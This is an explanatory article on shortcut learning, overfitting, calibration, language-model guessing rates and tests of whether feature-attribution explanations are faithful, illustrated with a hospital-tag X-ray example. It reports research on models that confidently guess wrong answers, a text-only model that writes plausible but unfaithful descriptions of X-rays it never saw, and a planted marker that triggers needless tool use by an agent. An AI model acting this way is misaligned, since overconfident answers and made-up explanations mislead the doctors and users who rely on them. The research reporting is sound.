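# Overconfidence in Black-Box Models: How Faithful Explanations Reveal Overfitting and Shortcuts, and How Misleading Ones Hide Them

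## Overfitting, shortcuts and why test scores miss them

A black-box model is a machine-learning model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner does not disclose how it works. Image classifiers, credit-scoring systems and the language models behind chatbots can all be black boxes. A training program adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs match a large collection of examples, and the resulting rule is spread across all of those parameters. A modest X-ray classifier from 2018 had 6,963,081 parameters, and a doctor could not tell from reading them why it labeled one patient's image "pneumonia" and not another's.

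People deciding whether to rely on such a model mostly look at its test score, which is how often it is right on examples it was not trained on. They may also ask for an explanation. For a black box, this is usually a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training, such as a heatmap that colours the parts of an image by how much they contributed to the output.

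A model is overconfident when it assigns higher probabilities to its predictions than its accuracy warrants. Agreement between the two is called calibration. People can also trust a model more than they should. These problems often occur together, but either can occur alone. People can trust a model too much even if it outputs no probabilities, and an overconfident model does little harm to users who have learned to discount its outputs.

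### What a test score catches

Developers normally split their data at random into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, which they hold back until the end. They do this to catch overfitting, which happens when a model learns peculiarities of the training data that do not hold in new data. In the extreme case, the model is a lookup table that gets every stored example right and can only guess on anything else.

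Neural networks can get close to that extreme. Large ones can fit a training set with randomly assigned labels, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recount in their survey *Memorization in deep learning*. Such a set contains no pattern to learn, so the network has to memorise individual examples. One measure in the survey is the probability that a model labels an example correctly after training on it, minus the probability that it does so when that example was left out of training. A difference near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it has memorised it. Some memorisation is useful, since a memorised rare case can help with similar rare cases later. Harmful overfitting, though, shows up as a high training score and a clearly lower test score.

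A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but has no proper connection to the task. Researchers also call it a spurious correlation. When a model relies on one, the result is called a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was watching the questioner's face. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) attributes some shortcuts to the world itself (waterbirds are more often near water) and others to how the data was collected. Either way, a random split puts the cue in both the training and test data, so the test score doesn't reveal the shortcut.

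### A hospital tag on 1,000 X-rays

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chest X-rays from one hospital, 500 are from sick patients and 500 from healthy ones. A small hospital tag is visible on 450 of the sick patients' images and 50 of the healthy patients' images. A rule that labels an image "sick" whenever it has a tag, and "healthy" otherwise, uses no information about the lungs. It still classifies 450 patients in each group correctly, so it scores 90%. It also scores about 90% on new images from the same hospital, because tags appear there in the same proportions. At a second hospital, also with 500 sick and 500 healthy patients, tags appear on half of each group's images. There the rule classifies only 250 patients in each group correctly and scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

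Two other rules make the comparison clearer. One has memorised the training images and guesses on any others. The other bases its answers on the lungs, and we can suppose it is right 85% of the time, wherever the images come from.

| Rule | Training images | Test images, same hospital | Images from the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises images, otherwise guesses | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads only the tag | 90% | 90% | 50% |
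| Reads the lungs | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The memoriser is easy to spot because its score drops from the first column to the second. The tag rule's score doesn't drop, and it beats the lung rule by five points, so a developer who keeps the model with the best test score will keep the wrong one. The tag rule's stated confidence doesn't reveal the problem either. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability of illness to every tagged image. At the first hospital that is exactly right, because 450 of the 500 tagged patients are sick. At the second hospital only half of the tagged patients are sick, so the same model is badly overconfident even though none of its parameters has changed.

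The example simplifies a real case from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The team gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The team scored its networks by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On pooled test images from those two sites, ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both sites scored 0.931 on the pooled images and 0.815 on images from the third system, in Indiana.

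The scores within each hospital are more informative than that drop. The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Knowing which hospital an image came from doesn't help when all the images come from the same one, so a good part of the 0.931 probably came from telling the two sites apart. Zech and colleagues then tested this directly by resampling the data so that only the difference in pneumonia rates changed. With equal rates at both sites, the network scored 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641, so strengthening the shortcut improved the test score while making the model worse. The Indiana scores are rough because those images included just 39 pneumonia cases, but the direction of the change is hard to dispute.

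All of these scores came from held-out images, so Zech and colleagues treat the problem as distinct from overfitting. They warn that clinicians who see only the internal score may believe the system is more accurate than it is, and that patients may be harmed as a result. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports the same pattern in COVID-19 models, which did well on held-out images from their own sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The researchers had expected that collecting the training data from a single region would help, but it did not prevent the drop.

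### Why networks take the easy cue

Ordinary training adjusts an image classifier towards the right labels without specifying which features it should use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have told them apart by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Instead it learned location, and it dropped to random guessing once the shapes moved. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, so how easy a cue is to learn depends on the network's architecture as well as the data.

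When several cues predict the label equally well, neural networks tend to use the simplest. In the experiments of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), every feature predicted the label perfectly, but the networks relied only on the simplest one, and scrambling all the others did not change their outputs. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that networks prefer cues in a fairly regular order, with colour ahead of orientation, for example.

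A network can favor an easy cue even when it is the worse predictor. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. In one of its artificial datasets, the proper feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would have. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and more depth increased it.

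More data sometimes helps, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when. They treat learning as compression. A rule has a fixed cost, the bits needed to write it down, plus a running cost, the bits it wastes on each example by predicting imperfectly. The learner ends up with whichever rule has the lowest total:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + (number of examples × bits wasted per example)

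Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per image, while the proper rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. The shortcut has the lower total up to 2,500 images, and after that the proper rule does. But with enough data, the same arithmetic will favour a complicated, unreliable cue if it predicts the labels still better. Marty and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits with planted colours and watermarks, and the dataset sizes at which networks switched cues closely tracked the predicted ones (a correlation of 0.976). Real cues overlap far more than these did, so the theory fits them less neatly. Still, it suggests that more X-rays from the same hospital would never teach a model to ignore the hospital tag, because the tag predicts illness better than the lungs do.

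The evidence on whether larger models avoid shortcuts is mixed. Much of it concerns CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with text. In *From What to How* (2025), larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling real members of a class from misleading look-alikes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that size alone did not guarantee robustness, and that models with carefully curated training data relied less on backgrounds. The broadest comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), covers 194 models that handle both images and text. It found that the amount and curation of training data predicted robustness more reliably than other design choices. Size probably helps somewhat, but a buyer cannot assume that a large model has no shortcuts.

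Newer systems still rely on shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 real-world misleading cues, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, and all 15 models they tested scored below chance on the original images. They built the collection from mistakes that one of those models, GPT-4o, had already made, so the scores make the problem look worse than it is. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer measure. It gave open models multiple-choice questions about medical images. Average accuracy was 62.63% with everything supplied and 53.96% with the image removed. In 306 questions the correct option was conspicuously longer or more specific than the rest, and evening out the options lowered accuracy by 6.58 percentage points. The models may still use images when they have them, but the overall score is poor evidence that they do.

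Shortcuts can affect a model's actions as well as its labels. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers planted a meaningless marker in the factual questions used to train a language-model agent that could search the web or run code. After training, the marker triggered needless searches, even on maths problems. A similar marker planted in the maths questions had almost no effect on needless use of code. This may be because the agent hardly improved at maths during training, and so had little occasion to learn the cue, whereas it improved steadily at the factual questions.

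### What an explanation could add

A test score measures how often a model is right. The table above doesn't show what the model used to reach its answers, but an explanation could. A heatmap that highlighted the tag, for example, would distinguish the tag rule from the lung rule without any images from the second hospital.

All of this depends on the explanation being faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually uses. A plausible explanation looks convincing to people but may not be faithful. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of plausible but unfaithful explanations. The researchers trained a small language model that cannot process images on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading image-reading models of the time, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also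 wrote explanations describing what the X-rays showed, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Those descriptions cannot have been faithful, because the model had no X-rays to describe. A reader who saw only the score and the explanations would have found both reassuring.

Testing at other hospitals is a more direct check than any explanation, and it should come first where the data exist, but it can miss shortcuts that work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. As Zech and colleagues point out, a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, such a model might score well at every site and still miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has not been treated yet. A faithful heatmap could reveal the mistake before the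 model misses such a patient, whereas one that highlighted the lung while the model relied on the tube would give doctors more reason to trust the model.

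## Measuring a model's overconfidence

Overconfidence is easier to check than reliance on a shortcut because the check doesn't require understanding how the model works inside. It requires only the model's predicted probabilities and a record of which predictions were right.

A classifier produces its probabilities in two steps. It first gives each possible class a raw score, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them. With two classes, that comes to:

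probability of "sick" = e^(logit for "sick") / (e^(logit for "sick") + e^(logit for "healthy"))

Suppose a model gives an X-ray a logit of 2 for "sick" and 0 for "healthy". The exponentials of these logits are 7.39 and 1, so the probability of illness is 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. If both logits double, to 4 and 0, the probability rises to 98%. The model answers "sick" both times, but its confidence, the probability it gives to the class it picks, has increased. A network could therefore double all its logits without changing its test accuracy.

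Training nevertheless pushes logits up. Developers usually train classifiers to minimise log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A right answer has a loss of 0.13 at 88% confidence and 0.02 at 98%. For a wrong answer, the loss rises from 2.13 to 4.02. Doubling the logits in this example therefore lowers the loss by 0.11 on every right answer and raises it by 1.89 on every wrong one, which reduces the average loss as long as the model is wrong less than about 5% of the time. A large network soon gets nearly all of its training examples right. It can then keep lowering its training loss just by becoming more confident, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. On new images, where the same network may be wrong a quarter of the time, the extra confidence raises the loss.

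### Calibration error

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p, a share p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are right. Out of 100 predictions at 80%, for example, 80 should be right. A real test set might contain only one prediction at exactly 83.1%, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is a made-up model that has made 1,000 predictions:

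| Average confidence in bin | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 116 | 58% | 2 points | 0.4 |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and this model's points all fall below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap may concern only a handful of them. Expected calibration error (ECE) deals with that by weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions:

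ECE = sum over all bins of (share of predictions in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

For the model in the table, ECE is 0.4 + 3.0 + 7.5 = 10.9 percentage points. Where a single badly calibrated range could be dangerous, researchers sometimes report the largest gap instead, which here is 15 points.

ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one. A worse problem is that a model can get a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the standard example of a model that attaches the same confidence to every answer, equal to its overall accuracy. The model in the table is right 726 times out of 1,000, so its ECE would be zero if it stated 72.6% every time. Its confidence then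 wouldn't help a doctor decide which diagnoses to double-check.

The Brier score is harder to game. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model in the table scores about 0.206. It would improve to 0.199 if it stated 72.6% every time, and to 0.192 if it stated each bin's true accuracy (58%, 70% or 80%). The last score is the best of the three because those probabilities are both calibrated and informative.

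### Accurate networks that were badly calibrated

Studies from 2005 found that neural networks gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues showed that this was no longer true of the networks used in 2017. They compared a five-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network had an ECE of 4.85%. The newer one classified more images correctly, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, so its ECE was 16.53%. Most of the other networks they tested, on text as well as images, had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

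The exceptions were two easy datasets, one of house numbers and one of news articles, where ECE was below 1%. Low ECE is weaker evidence of good calibration on easy datasets than on hard ones. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model that is wrong 2% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 2 points on average.

Guo and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time. Deeper and wider networks had higher calibration error, as did networks with batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range during training. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered calibration error, and the error kept falling as the penalty was increased well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. The researchers did not claim to have proved what caused these differences, but the weight decay result is what one would expect if growing logits were the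 problem, because smaller parameters tend to produce smaller logits.

Their training curves show this process. Partway through training a 110-layer network, they cut the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Both the error rate and the log loss on test images dropped immediately. The log loss then climbed for the rest of training, while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

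A model can get more answers right and still have a worse loss, as the two-class figures from earlier show. Suppose a model is right on 71 of 100 images, with 88% confidence on all of them. Its average log loss is 0.71. Later it is right on 73, with 98% confidence on all of them, and its average loss is 1.07. The two extra right answers reduce the loss a little, but each of the 27 wrong ones now adds nearly twice as much as before.

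Accuracy doesn't reveal this kind of overfitting. A developer who tracks only accuracy would see steady improvement and keep training while the model's probabilities got worse. Plotting log loss on held-out data would show the problem and takes no extra effort.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling shrinks the overly large logits by dividing them all by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 2, logits of 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, and confidence falls from 98% to 88%. A very high temperature pushes all classes towards equal probability. Developers keep the network's parameters fixed and choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples that the network did not train on. Scaling doesn't change which class has the highest logit, so accuracy stays the same.

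Adjusting this one number, the temperature, reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. It reduced another network's ECE on a set of bird photographs from 9.19% to 1.85%. Finding the best temperature takes a fraction of a second.

More elaborate corrections did no better, and one did much worse. Matrix scaling replaces T with a table of about 10,000 adjustable values for 100 classes, and it raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.49%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since so many values could fit the peculiarities of a small validation set. The success of a single number suggests that the networks' logits were too large by roughly the same factor everywhere.

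*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a finished model. But with two classes, it never changes the order of predictions from most to least confident, so a model that was more confident in a wrong diagnosis than in a right one will still be more confident in the wrong one.

### Sudden confidence during training

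Average confidence can hide what happens to individual training examples. *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2023) tracked the loss on each one. Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, a gap of about 5% opened between training and test accuracy. At the same time, the proportion of training images with a log loss below 0.2 jumped by 20%. A loss below 0.2 means the network gave the correct label a probability of at least 82%.

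To test whether the two events were connected, the team repeated the later part of training without some of the images. The gap between training and test accuracy was 4.84% with all images included, 4.42% without the images on which the network had only just become confident, and 5.57% without those on which it had been confident all along. After the team stopped training on the images with newly confident predictions, the loss on them rose by only about 0.01, which looks like memorisation.

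These differences are well under one percentage point, and a gap can narrow because training accuracy falls or because test accuracy rises. The result therefore only modestly supports the idea that late, sudden confidence is harmful. It is more useful for helping developers choose which training examples to inspect, namely those whose loss fell sharply late in training. High confidence alone is not a warning sign, because the images the network learned early and confidently helped it most.

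### Asking a language model how sure it is

A language model also turns logits into probabilities, but for the next word or piece of a word. The same answer can be worded in many ways, so these probabilities don't directly give the chance that an answer is right. Many companies also keep their models' logits private. Researchers therefore often ask the model to give a percentage for how likely its answer is to be right.

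*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that a confidence percentage stated by a model is only more generated text. On this view, a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often it is right when it uses the same words. The paper cites earlier findings that models' stated confidence is systematically too high when they are asked for it in common ways, and that models judge themselves less well on unfamiliar kinds of question.

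Tests of current models give the objection some support. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading language models for their confidence and graded the replies by Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. On questions with four options, someone who picks at random and states 25% each time gets a Brier score of 0.1875. A model that is right 75% of the time but states 100% each time gets a worse score of 0.25.

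A model's stated confidence can still be informative when the questions are extremely hard. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They dropped 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. About 71% of the time, the model had given a higher probability to a conjecture it settled than to one it didn't (an AUC of 0.714).

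That is well above chance, even though the model had already screened out everything it rated unlikely. The model's ranking would help a mathematician decide what to try first. But the AUC doesn't measure whether predictions given a 70% probability are right 70% of the time, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities and would be the same if they were all halved.

### How often language models guess

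Most users never ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. They see either a confident answer or an admission that the model doesn't know, so it matters how often a model gives a confident answer when it should have admitted it didn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with 3,000 factual questions in fields including law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer in their own words and without tools such as web search, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

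The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" describes it better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the test, gives the definition:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it failed to answer correctly.

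Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and the Google models ran at high effort while the others ran at maximum.

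These rates are easy to misread as the chance of getting a wrong answer. The firm also publishes accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Any two of the three figures are enough to work out the rest, at least roughly:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
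| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2, the newest Anthropic model tested, has the highest accuracy and net score. By this calculation, it also guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. It still gives fewer wrong answers overall than Claude Opus 5.5 because it misses fewer questions. Someone who can check the answers would probably prefer Fable, while someone who can't might be better off with one of the Gemini models, which avoid wrong answers far more often by declining to answer.

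The rate can also rise without a model guessing more. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20, for a rate of 50%. If its successor answers six of the declined questions correctly and changes in no other way, the rate rises to 20 / 34, or 59%. The rise from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra could have come about this way or through more guessing, and we can't tell which from the rates alone. The rate also seems to depend on effort, since Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high.

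Rates from earlier years are only roughly comparable, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the questions, removing the public ones and those that had become too easy. In late 2025, The Decoder reported rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 81% for GPT-5.1 on the first version of the test. Net scores give a firmer comparison, because the new questions lowered them for most models. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, which means a net score below zero. The four models in the table score between 46 and 67.

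Models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, presents its penalty for wrong answers as a remedy. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Grading can't fully explain the errors, however. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, proves that the first stage of training would lead a model to produce errors even if its training text contained none.

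The guessing rate also doesn't measure calibration. If a model is 60% sure of each of its answers to 100 questions and gets 60 right, it is perfectly calibrated on them, and answering all of them improves its net score. Yet its guessing rate on those questions is 100%, because it declined none of the 40 it missed. A rate of 50% or more shows that a model often answers when it would have done better to decline, but showing that it is overconfident requires stated probabilities.

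### When the test data share the shortcut

All of these measurements describe only the data the researchers used. Guo and colleagues state that their methods assume the training, validation and test data come from the same source. Calibration can be much worse on data from another source. If the hospital-tag model from the first section assigns 90% confidence to every answer, its ECE is zero at its own hospital, where temperature scaling has nothing to correct, and 40 points at the second.

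No calibration test at the first hospital could have revealed the shortcut, and recalibrating at the second wouldn't fix the model. The best temperature there would be as high as possible, which would bring every prediction down to 50%. The model would then be perfectly calibrated but would still rely on the tag.

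## Checking that an explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation could reveal problems that calibration tests at the first hospital miss. But an unfaithful heatmap can look as good as a faithful one, so someone has to check the heatmap against the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing an explanation's faithfulness with its plausibility. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it, and who takes that explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

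People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. If they understood the model well enough to do that, they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing a heatmap with the areas that doctors mark as diseased doesn't test faithfulness either, because if a model relies on the hospital tag in the image, a faithful heatmap should highlight the tag.

An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever a text classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

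Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read must leave something out, so there will always be some input where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for tests of whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### How attribution methods work

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. The simplest method, occlusion, replaces one part and records how much the output changes. It fails when either of two parts is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a model outputs "sick" if an image contains a lung shadow or a tag, and an image has both. Covering only one doesn't change the output, so both get a score of zero.

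Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this case better. The calculation adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each feature makes. In both of the two possible orders here, the first feature raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. Ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders, so SHAP, a widely used family of methods for calculating Shapley values, usually has to estimate the values or exploit the model's structure.

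A model can't run with features missing. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* describes how SHAP fills the gaps with background values, typically taken from other examples in the data. The choice of those values can determine the result.

LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, around a single input. For an image, it cuts the picture into patches and makes many copies with random patches blanked out. It runs the black box on every copy and then fits a linear model to the outputs, choosing the coefficients that minimise:

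sum over copies of [closeness to the original × (black-box output − surrogate output)²] + penalty for complexity

Each patch's coefficient shows how much its presence raises or lowers the output, and that becomes its score.

Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. It can be close to zero even for a decisive pixel, if the model is already so sure that a small change makes no difference. Integrated Gradients gets around this by moving in small steps from a baseline, often a black image, to the real one:

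score of a pixel = (pixel's value − its baseline value) × average gradient for that pixel along the way

The scores add up to the model's output for the image minus its output for the baseline. Two other gradient methods matter for the tests below. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser heatmap.

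### Two copies of the same feature

Even an exact calculation can give different answers depending on how it fills in missing features. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores a second feature, x2. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both average 0. We want to explain the output at x1 = x2 = 1.

Conditional Shapley values fill in a missing feature with the values it takes in the data when the known features are as they are. If we know that x2 is 1, then x1 must be 1 too. Interventional Shapley values break that link and draw the missing feature from the data as a whole, so x1 averages 0 whatever x2 is. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* gives formulas for both, and here they produce these average outputs:

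| Features known | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. In the interventional column, x1 adds 1 in either order, so x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0.

The conditional values measure how much an observer learns about the output from each feature. The interventional values measure how much the output depends on each feature when someone changes that feature alone. Someone looking for shortcuts needs the interventional values. If x1 were a sign of disease and x2 the hospital tag, the conditional values would give half the credit to a tag the model ignores. If x1 were the tag and x2 the sign of disease, they would give half the credit to a sign of disease the model never uses.

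But interventional values require running the model on combinations such as x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, which never occur in the data. This is harmless for a formula as simple as this one. A neural network, however, has not been trained on such combinations, so its outputs for them may be a poor guide to how it handles data from real patients.

Duplicated features also make explanations unstable. If a developer retrained on the same data, the new model might output x2 instead. Its predictions would be identical, but its interventional values would be 0 and 1. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When features are correlated, retraining can produce equally good models that rank two of them in opposite orders, so a ranking that puts every feature in order and stays the same after retraining must misdescribe at least one model. In their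 survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

In Caraker and colleagues' lending example, either income or the ratio of debt to income could come out as the main reason for refusing a loan, depending on the random seed. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting features as tied where their order keeps changing. This is a sensible way to find out which features matter for the task in general, but it would be the wrong way to audit a model already in use, because the average could hide that model's reliance on the tag.

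### Deleting the features ranked highest

If an attribution is faithful, removing the features it ranks highest should change the output quickly. Suppose we divide an X-ray into ten patches, one of which contains the tag, and the model gives a 90% probability of illness with the tag visible and 10% without it. We delete the patches one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and plot the probability after each deletion. The area under the curve is 0.14 if the tag is deleted first, 0.86 if it is deleted last, and 0.50 on average for random orders. An insertion test adds patches to a blank image in the same order, so a good ranking makes the probability rise quickly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that neither test needs anyone to annotate the right answer.

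An X-ray with black squares on it is unlike anything in the training data. The model's predicted probability may fall because the model needed what was under the squares, or because the image is now unfamiliar. The probability may also stay high for no good reason, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that even completely black images can produce high confidence. Filling the squares with something other than black doesn't fully solve this. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared several fillers and found that those that removed more information also made the images more unnatural.

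The ROAR ("remove and retrain") test is meant to separate the two explanations. Researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels from all the images, train a new model on the result and measure how far its accuracy falls. Deleted patches are no longer unfamiliar input, because the new model was trained on images that contain them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that several attribution methods did about as well on this test as random rankings.

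Retraining can also give a wrong measure of how much the original model relied on a feature. In the hospital example, suppose the developer removes the tag from every image without leaving a trace. The retrained model will learn to use the lungs and score 85%, so the tag will seem to have been worth only five percentage points, although the original model used nothing else. If the deletion instead leaves a visible blank, the blank will appear on exactly those images that had a tag. The retrained model can then score 90% by using the blank, and the tag will seem to have been worth nothing.

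A later test, ROAD, deals with this leak by filling the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining, according to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026). That paper's own method regenerates the input and also deletes an equal number of randomly chosen parts for comparison. The random comparison is easy to add and belongs in any deletion test, because a drop in the output is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful if random deletions cause the same drop.

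Well-known methods sometimes score worse than chance. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), the average insertion scores of SHAP and of MAPLE, another method based on linear surrogates, were below the random baseline. The explanations may have been poor, or the test and SHAP may have measured different things, since the test filled the missing features with random noise and SHAP may have filled them differently. Scores can also depend on the size of the patches and on whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

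A high score is even weaker evidence if the developer optimised the explanation for it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes attributions optimised for the insertion and deletion curves. The resulting ranking does identify pixels that control the output under the kind of deletion used in the optimisation. To learn whether it holds more generally, a user would need results where the deleted pixels are replaced with fillers not used in the optimisation.

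### Randomising the model's weights

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and comparing the new heatmap with the original at each stage.

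The heatmaps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the weights were randomized, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation barely changed, even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a model. A doctor would probably find such a heatmap convincing, because it highlights the outlines a doctor would look at in an X-ray.

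Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its explanation for a picture of a bird still showed the bird's shape after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar when they were ranked by the absolute value of their scores, but when the signs were included, the similarity disappeared almost as soon as randomisation began. The method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the shape of the input remains visible even when the gradient is meaningless.

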